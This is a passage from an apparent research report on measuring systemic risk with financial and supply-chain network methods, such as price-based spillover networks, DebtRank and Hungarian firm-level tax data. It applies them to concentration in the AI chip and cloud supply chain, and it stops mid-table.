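Suppose firm Y's return equals firm X's return plus independent noise. In calm months, X's return has a standard deviation of 1% and the noise has one of 2%, so the correlation between the two firms' returns is 1/√(1² + 2²) = 0.45. In a crisis, the standard deviation of X's return triples and nothing else changes, so the correlation rises to 3/√(3² + 2²) = 0.83. This rise would look like contagion to a researcher comparing the two periods, even though the link between the firms is no stronger than before.

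In *No Contagion, Only Interdependence* (2002), Forbes and Rigobon corrected the correlations between national stock markets for changes in volatility. They found that the markets were closely tied throughout, with virtually no increase in correlation during the 1987 crash, the Mexican devaluation of 1994 or the Asian crisis of 1997. Their correction is limited because it assumes that the researcher knows where the crisis started and that no outside shock hit both markets.

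Variance decompositions have the same problem. In the example, X accounts for 1/5 of the variance of Y's return in calm months and 9/13 in the crisis, so the measured link rises from 20% to 69%. The generalised decomposition can even produce positive connectedness when no shock passes between firms. For example, two firms' returns may never predict each other, but their monthly surprises may have a correlation of 0.8 because both depend on property prices. The formula gives each firm a weight of 1 for its own shocks and 0.8² = 0.64 for the other's. Rescaling these weights to add up to one makes the other firm's share 0.64/1.64, so total connectedness is 39%.

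In *Volatility Spillovers in China's Real Estate Crisis*, Manso (2026) measured connectedness among 97 Chinese property developers. The first event she examined was the government's 2020 announcement of the "three red lines", which limited how much developers could borrow. Manso interprets the network around that date mainly as a result of shared exposure to the property sector and a uniform shock to the market, although the limits at first applied to only 12 developers. These models also quickly become too large for the available data. With three lags, each firm's equation has 291 coefficients to estimate from a 100-day window, so she had to use a technique that shrinks most of them towards zero.

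As in the 2018 study, a common shock can still create links in pairwise Granger tests if it reaches some firms' prices later than others. Billio and colleagues found 142 links from banks to hedge funds out of 625 possible, but only 31 in the other direction, which is about what chance would produce. They suggest this is because banks lend to hedge funds. Another explanation is that hedge funds hold assets that seldom trade and so report some losses late. A bank's share price would then predict a fund's reported return even if their only connection was that both had lost money on the same kind of asset.

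To separate contagion from common exposure, they removed the part of each return that moved with the S&P 500 and ran the tests again. The pattern of links stayed much the same. This rules out the broad stock market as the main explanation, but not narrower common shocks. If falling house prices hit banks' shares in one month and mortgage insurers' shares in the next, the link from banks to insurers would remain, because the correction removes only movements shared with the S&P 500. An unexpected change in demand for AI computing could produce similar links among chip makers and cloud companies.

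The correction can also remove real contagion. When one large firm's failure drags down the whole market, removing the market's movement also removes part of the damage the firm caused. Adjusting prices alone cannot show how much of the market's fall contributed to the firm's failure and how much resulted from it.

### Comparing inferred links with recorded loans

*Interconnectedness in the interbank market* (Brunetti, Harris and colleagues, 2019) uses both recorded and inferred networks of European banks from 2006 to 2012. The recorded links come from 464,772 trades among 212 banks on e-MID, an electronic market where banks lend to one another, mostly overnight. A link runs from lender to borrower if the two traded during the month. The inferred network covers the 54 banks with listed shares and uses the pairwise test of Billio and colleagues.

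| Period | Density, inferred from prices | Density, recorded loans | Largest group, prices | Largest group, loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2006 – August 2007 | 4.2% | 6.4% | 34% | 48% |
| August 2007 – September 2008 | 5.4% | 5.6% | 44% | 41% |
| September 2008 – April 2009 | 10.6% | 4.2% | 71% | 24% |
| April 2009 – December 2012 | 12.6% | 4.1% | 77% | 18% |

The "largest group" columns show the share of banks in the largest set in which every bank can reach every other by following the arrows.

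After Lehman failed, the network inferred from share prices became more than twice as dense as before the crisis, while the network of loans between banks lost about a third of its density. Banks were hoarding cash instead of lending it to one another, and investors were marking down all bank shares together. Brunetti and colleagues conclude that the price network reflects investors' view of the risks banks have in common, and the loan network reflects what the banks themselves do.

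They describe the two networks as behaving similarly before the crisis, but the price network may have contained few real links then. Its density before August 2007 was 4.2%, and chance alone would give about 5% at the 5% significance level that Billio and colleagues use.

Some of the contrast may come from the data. E-MID handled about a fifth of euro interbank lending at the start and less later, and the average number of banks active each day fell from 129 to 69, so some lending may have moved elsewhere. The price network stayed dense into 2011 and thinned in the second half of that year, when the autumn 2008 crash would have dropped out of a 36-month window. That part of the pattern could be an artefact like the one Geraci and Gnabo found for AIG. The rise itself probably is not, since daily data with 44-day windows gave similar results.

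A more important limit is that the trading data identified banks only by home region. Brunetti and colleagues could compare the overall shape of the networks but could not check whether a particular inferred link matched a particular loan, so their study gives no error rate for inferred links. It does show that the number of inferred links can rise while the number of real transactions falls.

A thinner network of loans is not necessarily safer. Here, it meant that banks could no longer borrow from one another. The concentration index for e-MID trading more than tripled, from 0.016 to 0.052, as fewer banks did more of the remaining business. A supervisor with the trading records would have seen the market shrinking from either the links or the index, but share prices alone would have suggested that banks were becoming more connected.

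The researchers also used each network to forecast eight economic and financial series from January 2009 to March 2010. The loan network had smaller errors for seven of them, including retail sales and a survey of purchasing managers, though two of the seven differences were not statistically significant. The price network had smaller errors for the gap between two interbank interest rates, a gauge of banks' health, averaging 0.23 against the loan network's 0.79. The forecasts all start after Lehman's failure, so they provide little evidence of whether either network would have predicted the crisis.

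### Lead times and false alarms

Billio and colleagues examined two windows before the crisis. The number of links was well above the chance level from October 2002 to September 2005, but not from July 2004 to June 2007. A supervisor who followed their 5.5% rule would have received a warning years too early and then none just before the crisis began. Their separate measure of how closely all the returns move together also fell between the two windows.

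The ranking of firms was a better predictor than the total. The researchers ranked the 100 institutions by outgoing links and compared that ranking with each institution's largest percentage loss between July 2007 and December 2008. Firms with more outgoing links tended to lose more, in both windows. Incoming links did not predict losses, which is odd if they measure vulnerability, as the 2018 study assumes. The relationship for outgoing links is real but weak. Because both variables are ranks, the coefficient of 0.25 from the later window is close to an ordinary correlation, so the link count explains about 6% of the variation in losses.

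Of the 20 firms with the most outgoing links to other sectors in 2002–2005, seven were also among the 20 biggest losers, compared with four expected by chance. The 20 most-linked firms included AIG and the mortgage company Fannie Mae, but also the health insurer UnitedHealth, and they did not include Lehman Brothers, Bear Stearns or Washington Mutual. Some of the seven matches are doubtful. The paper counts the insurer ACE among eleven bankruptcies, although ACE never failed and now trades as Chubb. Kingate Global was a feeder fund for Bernard Madoff's fraud, so its collapse is not evidence of losses spreading between banks.

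Adding leverage and a measure of common movement raised the matches to 12 out of 20. However, the weights for combining the three rankings came from a regression on the losses that the list was supposed to predict, so no supervisor could have known the weights in 2005.

*Systemic Risk and the Macroeconomy* (Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt, 2016) tested whether 19 measures of systemic risk could predict bad outcomes for the real economy, such as sharp falls in industrial production, using only data available beforehand. The 19 included versions of both network measures described here and a concentration index of financial firms' sizes. Few had much predictive power alone. The volatility of financial firms' shares was among the better predictors, and an index that combined many measures did better still. A network measure should therefore predict better than share volatility before a supervisor relies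 on it.

Recent work on cryptocurrencies shows how hard it is to anticipate crises. *ASRI* (Farzulla and Maksakov, 2026) built a risk index from four components and tested it on four crises between 2022 and 2023. With a fixed threshold, the index detected three of them, on average 19 days ahead, but calculating one component differently cut the lead to about five days. With thresholds set using only earlier data, it detected all four. For the first two crises, though, the alarm had been on for 47% to 59% of the index's history, and only about one alarm in eight was correct.

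Farzulla and Maksakov also tested how often their index was higher on a crisis day than on a calm one. It was higher about 87% of the time, and so was the VIX, a standard measure of expected stock-market volatility that contains no information about cryptocurrencies. A Diebold–Yılmaz index scored 67%, but they warn that this comparison is circular because they calculated that index from the four components of their own. With only four crises, small differences between these scores are not meaningful. Such candour is unusual in this literature, and other indices might look no better after the same checks.

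Testing a warning method on firms chosen after a crisis makes it look better than it is. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Risk in the U.S. Banking System*, measured spillovers among eight US banks in the year to March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic, which both failed that spring, were strong net transmitters, especially in May to July 2022, which would be a lead of eight months or more. But the researchers had picked four of the banks because they failed and the other four because they were competitors. The third strong transmitter, Western Alliance, survived, while Silvergate and Signature failed without standing out. Because half the sample failed, three banks picked at random would usually include one or two failures, so finding two among the three flagged banks is hardly better than chance.

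Price networks may also be late to signal a crisis. Jing and Rocha (2026), in *When market boundaries weaken*, followed 381 cryptocurrencies, national currencies and US shares from 2017 to 2024. The three groups stayed fairly separate in calm periods and mixed under stress. They note that whole-sample estimates can therefore understate the ties that appear in bad times. A low price-based interface share during a boom is thus weak evidence that sectors would stay separate in a crash.

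### Rebuilding a network from totals

Besides prices, researchers can infer links from the totals that banks often report for their lending to and borrowing from all other banks, without naming those banks. They look for a network that fits these totals, but many different networks fit the same totals.

Suppose banks A and B have lent 60 and 40, and banks C and D have each borrowed 50. The standard method, maximum entropy, spreads the loans as evenly as the totals allow. Each estimated loan equals the lender's total times the borrower's total, divided by all lending, so A's loan to C is 60 × 50/100 = 30. Two other networks fit the same totals with only three loans each.

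| Network | A to C | A to D | B to C | B to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Sparse network 1 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Sparse network 2 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 |

If D defaults and repays nothing, B loses 20 in the even network, 40 in sparse network 1 and nothing in sparse network 2. With capital of 30, B fails only in sparse network 1. The totals, and any concentration index calculated from them, are the same in all three networks.

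Real interbank networks are usually sparse, so maximum entropy tends to make them look safer than they are. *Filling in the Blanks* (Anand, Craig and von Peter, 2015) proposed the opposite extreme, a network with as few links as the totals permit. In stress tests, this method overestimated contagion while maximum entropy underestimated it, and the paper recommends using the two together as a range. *The missing links* (Anand et al., 2018) compared several reconstruction methods on 25 financial markets in 13 jurisdictions where the true network was known. No method was best by every standard, partly because a method can place the links well and still get the size of the exposures wrong.

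This approach at least starts from recorded amounts, and the direction of its errors is known. Something similar might work for AI chips, using chip makers' sales and cloud companies' spending as the two sets of totals. Both would have to cover the same goods, but cloud companies' published capital spending also includes buildings and power equipment.

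## Networks built from recorded bank exposures and tax data

When banks and companies have to report their links, an authority can use those records instead of estimating the links from share prices or totals. It can simulate how much the system would lose if a particular firm failed, and check whether sector totals would have led to the same answer. Two sets of records have made this possible: the loans and securities that euro-area banks report to central banks and supervisors, and the sales that Hungarian companies report for tax.

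### What authorities record about banks

The euro area's who-to-whom accounts record how much each sector of a country's economy has lent to, or invested in, every other sector. Sánchez Serrano used them in *Sectoral interconnectedness in the euro area economies* to map these links in each of the 20 euro-area countries at the end of 2024. Each map covers loans, deposits, debt securities and listed shares among nine domestic sectors and the rest of the world. Banks are at the centre of the map in 16 countries. In Cyprus, Ireland, Luxembourg and Malta, investment funds and other financial institutions are far larger than the domestic economy and mostly channel foreign savings into foreign investments.

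The accounts report only sector totals, so they don't show which firms hold the exposures. Sánchez Serrano also warns that a central position doesn't make a sector a source of contagion. To judge whether it is one, a supervisor needs to know the weak points in the sector's balance sheet or have a model of how losses spread.

Large-exposure reports name firms. In the European Union, a bank must report any exposure to a single client, or to a group of connected clients, that reaches 10% of its core capital, and the exposure normally may not exceed 25%. The reports therefore cover the links most likely to make a bank fail, but they omit smaller ones whose total may be large.

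Transaction-level collections supply much of the remaining data. AnaCredit has monthly data on individual bank loans above €25,000. Other collections list which bank holds which security, or record short-term borrowing against securities each day. Each collection has its own definitions and timetable, and a single banking group may appear under the names of dozens of subsidiaries.

*Integrating granular data into a multilayer network* (Aarab, Gottron and colleagues, 2023) describes how European Central Bank staff combined eight such datasets. They started from the official list of 114 large banking groups and used a shared register of identifiers to find every subsidiary. They added each subsidiary's records to its parent's, removed loans within a group, and reconciled data on outstanding amounts with data on single transactions. The result covers one date, June 2021, when all the datasets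 were available.

Aarab and colleagues separated five kinds of connection between banks: long-term credit, short-term credit, holdings of each other's securities, short-term secured funding, and investments in the same outside assets, which expose banks to common shocks. The five networks had different shapes, and different banks were central in each. The researchers found that merging the networks can misidentify the most important institutions in a particular market, so an analyst who treats every link alike can be misled even with complete records.

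### DebtRank: how a loss passes from borrower to lender

Estimating how far a loss would spread requires both a map of loans and a rule for when lenders lose money. Under the simplest rule, a lender loses money only when its borrower defaults. *DebtRank* (Battiston, Puliga and colleagues, 2012) introduced a method of the same name in which the lender loses money before the borrower defaults. If a borrower loses 20% of its capital, the lender writes 20% off the value of the loan, on the reasoning that a weaker borrower is more likely to default.

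In the original version, each bank passes on distress only once. Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015), in *DebtRank*, derived a version from bank balance sheets in which later losses keep moving. Its update rule is

h_i(t+1) = min[1, h_i(t) + Σ_j Λ_ij (h_j(t) − h_j(t−1))].

Here h_i(t) is the fraction of its starting capital that bank i has lost by step t. Λ_ij is the amount that i has lent to j, divided by i's starting capital. The inner bracket is j's latest loss, which i has to absorb in proportion to its loan. The minimum caps the loss at 100%, when the bank fails. A failed bank drops out of the sum once its lenders have written off their loans to it.

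An invented example has three banks that lend in a circle.

| Lender | Borrower | Loan | Lender's capital | Loan ÷ capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |
| C | B | 40 | 50 | 0.8 |
| A | C | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |

Suppose A loses 20 on bad mortgages, which is 20% of its capital. B writes 20% off its loan of 50 to A and loses 10, or 10% of its capital. C writes 10% off its loan of 40 to B and loses 4, or 8% of its capital. A then writes 8% off its loan of 50 to C and loses another 4. Each round of losses is a fifth as large as the one before, because the three banks' loan-to-capital ratios multiply to 0.2 (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5). In the end A has lost 25, B 12.5 and C 5, so the initial loss of 20 has grown to 42.5.

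The total loss depends heavily on the rule for passing losses between banks. The original DebtRank stops when the loss first returns to A, which gives a total of 38. If lenders lose money only after a default, the total stays at 20 because no bank fails.

Whether a loss grows also depends on capital. If every bank had half as much capital and the same loans, each ratio would double and their product would rise from 0.2 to 1.6. Even a tiny loss would then grow on each trip around the loop until a bank failed. Measures that only count links, such as reach and the interface share, would not change, because the links would be the same. Bardoscia and colleagues prove more generally that whether shocks die out or grow depends on the largest eigenvalue of the table of ratios, a single number that a supervisor could track. If it is above 1, at least one bank will fail, whatever the initial shock.

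Researchers outside central banks have seldom had the data to use DebtRank properly. Battiston and colleagues applied it to 22 institutions that borrowed heavily from the US Federal Reserve's emergency programmes in 2008–2010. Loans among the institutions were confidential, so the researchers used the institutions' shareholdings in one another instead. On average, the failure of one institution would have affected 8% of the network's value at the start of the crisis and 52% at its peak. The shareholdings date from the end of 2007, so this rise probably reflects the institutions' falling market values, not new links. Bardoscia and colleagues studied 183 listed European banks but had only each bank's total lending and borrowing, so they averaged their results across 100 networks rebuilt from those totals.

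Ferracci and Cimini (2021), in *Systemic risk in empirical interbank networks*, used recorded loans from the e-MID market to test whether the pattern of links adds anything to the information in balance sheets. For each year from 2005 to 2012, they generated 1,000 random networks in which each bank had, on average, the same number of partners and the same total lending and borrowing as in the real network. They then ran DebtRank on the real network and the random ones.

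Total market losses were usually about the same in the real network as in the random ones. In 2009, after Lehman's failure, the real network lost about 15% less than the random ones when the initial shock was small, perhaps because banks had become careful about whom they lent to. In 2012 it lost about 47% more, but the random networks varied so much that year that the gap was only 1.3 standard deviations. Individual banks, however, were often much more or less dangerous than one would expect from their balance sheets.

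On this evidence, totals may be enough to estimate the overall level of risk in calm years, while ranking the banks requires knowing the links between them. However, the random networks kept each bank's number of partners, which a supervisor with only totals would not know. Ferracci and Cimini also had to estimate every bank's capital, because the e-MID data do not name the banks. When they instead assumed that lenders lose money only after a borrower defaults, the differences between real and random networks almost disappeared.

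### Whether a central banking sector signals a crisis

DebtRank estimates the damage after something has gone wrong. In *Interconnectedness of the banking sector as a vulnerability to crises*, Peltonen, Rancan and Sarlin tested whether a network can help predict a banking crisis, using quarterly data on 14 European countries from 2000 to early 2012. Their network has 98 points, one for each of seven sectors in each country, including banks, households and government.

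The researchers measured the total value of each country's banking sector's incoming and outgoing links, how often the sector lies on the shortest routes between other sectors, and how quickly it can reach them. They condensed these measures into a few variables and added them to a standard warning model based on indicators such as credit, house prices and government debt. The model had to identify the 24 months before a crisis.

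The researchers scored the model on AUC and usefulness. AUC, a ranking score, is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a random pre-crisis quarter than to a random calm one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Usefulness measures how much the model improves on the best policy that ignores it, with 100% for a perfect model. The figures below assume a policymaker who weights a missed crisis at 0.8 and a false alarm at 0.2.

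| Test | Score | Without network measures | With network measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data used to fit the model | AUC | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Same data used to fit the model | Usefulness | 23% | 49% |
| Re-estimated each quarter from 2005 | AUC | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Re-estimated each quarter from 2005 | Usefulness | 50% | 51% |

The second test is closer to what a supervisor would face, and there the network model's gain in usefulness almost disappears. It caught 71 of the 96 pre-crisis quarters with 80 false alarms, while the standard model caught 76 with 102 false alarms. For a policymaker who puts a weight of 0.9 on missed crises, the network model did better, catching 93 quarters with 110 false alarms, compared with 86 quarters and 159 false alarms for the standard model.

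Even this test wasn't fully in real time, because the model was trained on quarters labeled "pre-crisis" before anyone could have known they were. The sample also contains only one wave of crises. Eleven of the 14 countries had a crisis, and all eleven crises began between mid-2007 and the end of 2008, so any variable that was unusually high across Europe in the mid-2000s would have looked like a good predictor.

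Only the links between banking sectors in different countries are recorded amounts. Peltonen and colleagues estimated the links within each country from sector totals, using maximum entropy. The recorded links alone raised usefulness in the first test from 23% to 38%. Adding the estimated links raised it to 49%, but because those links contain only information already in the sector totals, this part of the improvement came from using the totals in a new way.

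### Hungary's firm-to-firm sales

Supply chains resemble AI more closely than interbank lending does. A factory may depend on a part that only one firm makes, whereas a bank that loses one lender can often borrow from another because money is interchangeable.

Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, used Hungarian value added tax records, which show who sold to whom and for how much. Their network for 2017 contains 91,595 firms. For each firm they calculated an economic systemic risk index, the fraction of the network's total output that would disappear if that firm failed and nobody replaced it:

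ESRI_i = Σ_j (s_j/S)(1 − r_j),

where s_j is firm j's sales, S is the sales of all firms, and r_j is the fraction of j's output that remains after firm i has failed.

They find r_j by simulating the failure step by step. The failed firm's customers lose an input and cut production, and then their own customers do the same. The failed firm's suppliers lose a buyer and need fewer inputs. The simulation continues until output stops changing, and each firm's final output is the lower of the two levels implied by lost inputs and lost buyers.

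The effect of a supplier's failure on a customer depends on whether the input is essential. A tyre maker cannot work without rubber, but it can manage for a while without consultants. Suppose a firm spends 90 on one input and 10 on another, and the supplier of the second fails. If the firm treats its inputs as interchangeable, output falls by 10%. If the second input is essential, output falls to zero, even though that input is only 10% of the firm's spending.

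Diem and colleagues had no survey of what each firm needs, so they tried four assumptions.

| Assumption | Firms in the top group | Output lost if any one of them fails |
|---|---|---|
| Physical producers need physical inputs but can do without services | 32 | about 23% |
| Physical producers need all their inputs | 47 | about 23% |
| Every firm needs all its inputs | 66 | about 42% |
| No input is essential | no distinct group | much lower |

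Under the first assumption, which they consider realistic, 32 firms (0.035% of the total) account for 45% of the risk the index measures. Only 165 firms have an index above 1%. The number of dangerous firms and the size of the damage both depend on the assumption about essential inputs, so the 23% is a model result, not a forecast.

The 32 firms have almost the same index because most of them depend on one another. About two-thirds form a tight cluster in which the failure of any member stops the rest, and the others supply that cluster. Size is a good guide to the index for most firms, but not within this top group, where the largest firm is roughly 10,000 times the size of the smallest. A small supplier is dangerous only because of the customers that depend on it, and would become less dangerous if they found a second source.

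A list of such firms goes out of date quickly. Of the 32 firms in the top group in 2016, only 20 were still there in 2017. A new supplier or a change in market share can move a firm in or out. Diem and colleagues had no direct data on substitutability, so they used market shares and assumed that a supplier with a small share of its market is easy to replace. Their index therefore uses market shares, as the concentration index does, and adds information about who buys what.

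*ESRIcascade.jl* (2026) presents software for calculating the index quickly and reports that its results have informed government work on supply-chain risk. *Inferring supply networks from mobile phone data* (2021) applied the index to links estimated from phone records and found a similar core of around 50 to 65 high-risk firms. However, an inferred network can have the right number of high-risk firms even if they are the wrong firms.

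### Shocks of equal size on different firms

Diem and colleagues used the Hungarian records to test what is lost in sector totals, beginning with the country's 69 makers of electronic components. They removed 18% of that sector's activity in three ways: by shrinking every firm equally, by closing one firm, and by cutting another's activity by 59%. The three cases look identical in sector data, but each hurt different industries. Firms with the same official label often trade with different industries. Among pairs of these component makers, 56% had no supplier industry in common, and 85% had no customer industry in common.

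Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks*, then ran the test on the whole economy. They explain the problem with an invented example in which parts makers sell to two assemblers, one supplying only industry X and the other only industry Y. A quarter of all parts production then disappears.

| What happens | Loss in industry X | Loss in industry Y |
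|---|---|---|
| Sector data: parts output falls by 25% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Firm data: a supplier of the first assembler closes | 25% | 0% |
| Firm data: a supplier of the second assembler closes | 0% | 33% |

The sector calculation spreads the damage over both industries and is wrong about each.

For the real test, they used the 2019 network, with 243,399 firms and about 1.1 million links. They made a second, coarser network by adding up the same sales between 86 industries, so the two networks differ only in their level of detail. The shock was the first wave of COVID-19, measured by how many employees each firm lost between January and May 2020. For firms without employment data, they drew values from similar firms.

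They then created 1,000 alternative shocks, drawing each firm's loss at random from the actual losses of firms in its industry. They kept each industry's total loss the same in every shock, so all 1,000 would look identical to a supervisor who had only sector data. They simulated how each shock spread through the firm network, using the model used for the risk index, and compared the results with those from the industry network.

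The industry network showed a loss of 9.6% of output for every shock. In the firm network, the actual COVID shock reduced output by 11.5%, and the 1,000 alternative shocks reduced it by between 10.5% and 15.3%. The industry network understated the loss by about 19% on average and by 37% in the worst case. The understatement was largest when the shock hit firms with a high risk index.

The errors were larger for single industries. For the typical industry, the most damaging of the 1,000 shocks caused twice the loss of the least damaging. Sector data understated the average loss most for makers of computers, electronics and optical products, by about 60%. They overstated it by 150% for firms that provide support services to finance and insurance.

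The model may exaggerate, because real firms can often make do with other inputs. Diem and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two less strict models.

| Model | Loss from sector data | Range of losses from firm data |
|---|---|---|
| Some inputs are essential | 9.6% | 10.5–15.3% |
| Inputs can fully replace one another | 5.5% | 9.5–10.8% |
| Prices and quantities adjust (loss of GDP) | 5.5% | 5.8–8.2% |

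In all three, the sector estimate is below the lowest of the 1,000 firm-level estimates. The spread changes much more, from 4.8 percentage points when some inputs are essential to 1.3 when none are. Which firms are hit therefore matters for the national total mainly when those firms make products that others cannot do without. Many people believe this is true of advanced chips.

This study isolates the difference between sector and network views more cleanly than any other, but it compares one simulation with another. The researchers take the 14.2% fall in Hungary's GDP in the second quarter of 2020 as a sign that their simulated losses are realistic. The fall doesn't show that the firm model predicted better than the sector model, because GDP and output in the network are different quantities. The researchers acknowledge that some sector models have forecast well, and that no theory yet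 explains when sector data will understate losses rather than overstate them.

The percentages will not apply directly to AI. A Hungarian industry contains more than 2,000 firms on average, so it is very hard to tell from a sector total which firms have been hit. In an AI layer where one firm sells 80% of the output, that firm is almost certainly in trouble if output falls by 80%. The total still doesn't show which customers depended on the firm or whether they have an alternative.

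### The 2011 Japanese earthquake

The earthquake that struck north-eastern Japan in March 2011 provides evidence from a real event rather than a simulation. Vasco Carvalho and co-authors found that firms far from the disaster area did worse if they had customers or suppliers inside it, even when the connection was indirect. The supply links are the likely reason, because whether a factory was damaged depended on its location, not on who its customers were. Diem and colleagues cite the study as a case of disruption cascading along supply chains.

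Evidence from the earthquake supports the mechanism in the Hungarian model, especially the assumption that firms struggle to replace lost inputs at short notice. It doesn't confirm the ranking of firms or the 23% figure, because an earthquake hits many firms in one region at once, while the index removes a single firm and leaves everything else intact.

### What the records for AI lack

The Hungarian network covers nearly all trade within the country. Nobody has a similar record for AI, and tax data are unlikely to provide one. The United States, where Nvidia, the big cloud companies and most frontier developers are based, is the only OECD country without a value added tax. The Hungarian data also leave out imports and exports. This limits their use for Hungary, but the same gap would make tax data unusable for a supply chain in which Dutch machines make chips in Taiwan for American designers.

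The data also lack the amounts needed to calculate DebtRank, which requires the size of each loan and the capital of each lender. In the three-bank example, halving the capital made the loss grow instead of shrink. News reports that one AI company has invested in another, or agreed to buy computing power from it, often give a headline figure but not how much has been paid. Bank records would show how much banks have lent to the industry, but not how much AI companies owe one another.

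Production data may be the hardest gap to fill. The 2024 Hungarian study could draw on a survey of experts about which inputs 56 industries need in the short term. In the AI supply chain, how soon a buyer needs an input differs by link. A developer that loses its cloud provider may have to stop serving customers the same day. A cloud company that stops receiving new chips can keep running the ones it has, so its growth suffers before its current output does. A model that treated both inputs as essential would show production stopping at once in both cases, overstating the immediate damage from a chip maker's failure.

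## Layer market shares and network measures compared on a small AI supply chain

Without records like Hungary's, a supervisor of the AI industry would have to start with market shares. Research firms estimate these for most layers, some of them every quarter. The estimates are good enough to find the tightest bottlenecks without network data.

### Market shares by layer

TSMC held a record 72.5% of the world's contract chip manufacturing in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), which cites the research firm TrendForce. Squaring that share alone gives a concentration index of 0.53, and the other manufacturers' shares would raise it. That market also includes chips for phones and cars, and TSMC's position in AI is stronger. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* puts its 2024 share of the most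 advanced chips at 90%. It also cites TSMC's management as saying that 99% of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run models, use the company's technology, which gives an index of about 0.98 for accelerators. TSMC depends in turn on ASML, the only company to have commercialised the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the latest chips.

Nvidia has about 90% of the accelerator market, according to *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a review of its challengers by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Its share of accelerators in use is lower because some companies design their own chips. In *Who owns the world’s compute?*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that Google holds around 25% of all AI computing capacity sold since 2022, and that about three-quarters of this runs on Google's own processors, called TPUs. TPUs therefore make up about 19% of the total, leaving at most 81% for Nvidia. Measured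 this way, the index for accelerator design is at most 0.69, compared with at least 0.81 if Nvidia's share is 90%. Neither figure is precise. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two.

High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and feeds it data. In *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*, Jie (2026) reports second-quarter shares of 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron, which add up to 101% because of rounding. The index was 0.39, down from 0.42 one quarter earlier. Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into a single component, is much more concentrated. An economist at the trade credit insurer Atradius, quoted in GTR's *Highly concentrated trade flows pose growing risks to AI supply chain*, says TSMC controls roughly 90% of capacity.

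Cloud computing looks competitive by comparison. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, and no other firm has more than 4%. The index is about 0.14, the same as in a market of seven equal firms. These figures cover all cloud spending, most of which has long been unrelated to AI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

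Reliable figures are scarcest for models. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the computing power of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million operating worldwide. But computing power is a poor stand-in for sales, and the figure leaves out Google DeepMind, which uses slightly under half of Google's capacity.

| Layer | Largest shares | Concentration index |
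|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML 100% | 1 |
| Contract manufacturing, all chips | TSMC 72.5% | at least 0.53 |
| Manufacturing of AI accelerators | TSMC 99% | 0.98 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC about 90% | at least 0.81 |
| Accelerator design, by market share | Nvidia about 90% | at least 0.81 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | 0.39 |
| Cloud computing, all uses | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | 0.14 |
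| Models | no reliable sales shares | unknown |

A supervisor with only this table would rightly look first at ASML, TSMC and Nvidia. Comparing the rows also shows that TSMC appears three times. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* confirms that the leading designers get both their processor wafers and their advanced packaging from TSMC, so a single earthquake or blockade could stop both. Anthropic and SpaceX, which bought xAI this year, have entered the top ten cloud providers for the first time, according to Haranas, so some developers now compete with the firms that rent them computing power.

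Market shares don't show how much of each layer's output goes to AI. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of the advanced processor silicon. If silicon ran short, AI firms could perhaps outbid phone makers for some of the remaining 88%, but in packaging and memory they would have almost nobody to outbid. TSMC supplies both the silicon and the packaging, and the two look equally concentrated, but a packaging shortage would be harder to relieve.

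### Nine firms connected in two ways

An invented supply chain can show what the network measures add. Three chip designers sell to three cloud providers, which sell to three developers. Each firm has a third of the market in its layer, so the concentration index in every layer is 3 × (1/3)² = 0.33.

In the parallel version, each designer supplies one cloud and each cloud supplies one developer, which makes three separate chains with 6 links in total. In the crossed version, every designer supplies every cloud and every cloud supplies every developer, which makes 9 + 9 = 18 links.

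| Measure | Parallel | Crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 6 | 18 |
| Concentration index in each layer | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Interface share | 100% | 100% |
| Reach of a chip designer in two steps | 2 | 6 |
| Katz centrality of a chip designer | 1.02 | 5.39 |

Market shares are the same in both versions, and so is the interface share, which here is the share of links that join different layers instead of different sectors. In finance the interface share can vary, because banks lend to other banks as well as to insurers. The layers of the AI supply chain are stages of production, and chip designers sell to clouds but seldom to one another, so nearly every supply link joins two layers, however the firms are connected. The interface share would still be 100% if two of the three parallel chains disappeared.

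With real AI firms, the figure would probably fall somewhat short of 100%, mostly because some firms work in several layers and an analyst has to assign each of them to one. The interface share could then change from one year to the next simply because an analyst had moved Amazon to a different layer.

Reach does distinguish the two versions. A designer can affect one cloud and one developer in the parallel version, but all six clouds and developers in the crossed version. Katz centrality, which also counts the separate routes between firms, increases even more. By both measures, the crossed version looks more dangerous.

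### The loss when one designer fails

Whether the crossed version is more dangerous depends on what the cloud providers do when they can't get some of their chips. Suppose one designer fails, the other two cannot expand, and chips already installed don't count.

If chips from different designers are interchangeable, a cloud that loses a third of its chips loses a third of its capacity. In the parallel version, one cloud loses all its chips and its developer stops, while the other two chains keep running, so developers as a group lose a third of their output. In the crossed version, every cloud loses a third of its chips and every developer loses a third of its computing power, so the total loss is again a third.

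If every input is essential, as some are in the Hungarian simulations, a cloud stops when any of its suppliers stops. The parallel version still loses a third of its output, because each cloud has only one supplier and the designer's failure stops one cloud. In the crossed version, all three clouds need the failed designer, so all output stops.

| Assumption | Parallel | Crossed |
|---|---|---|
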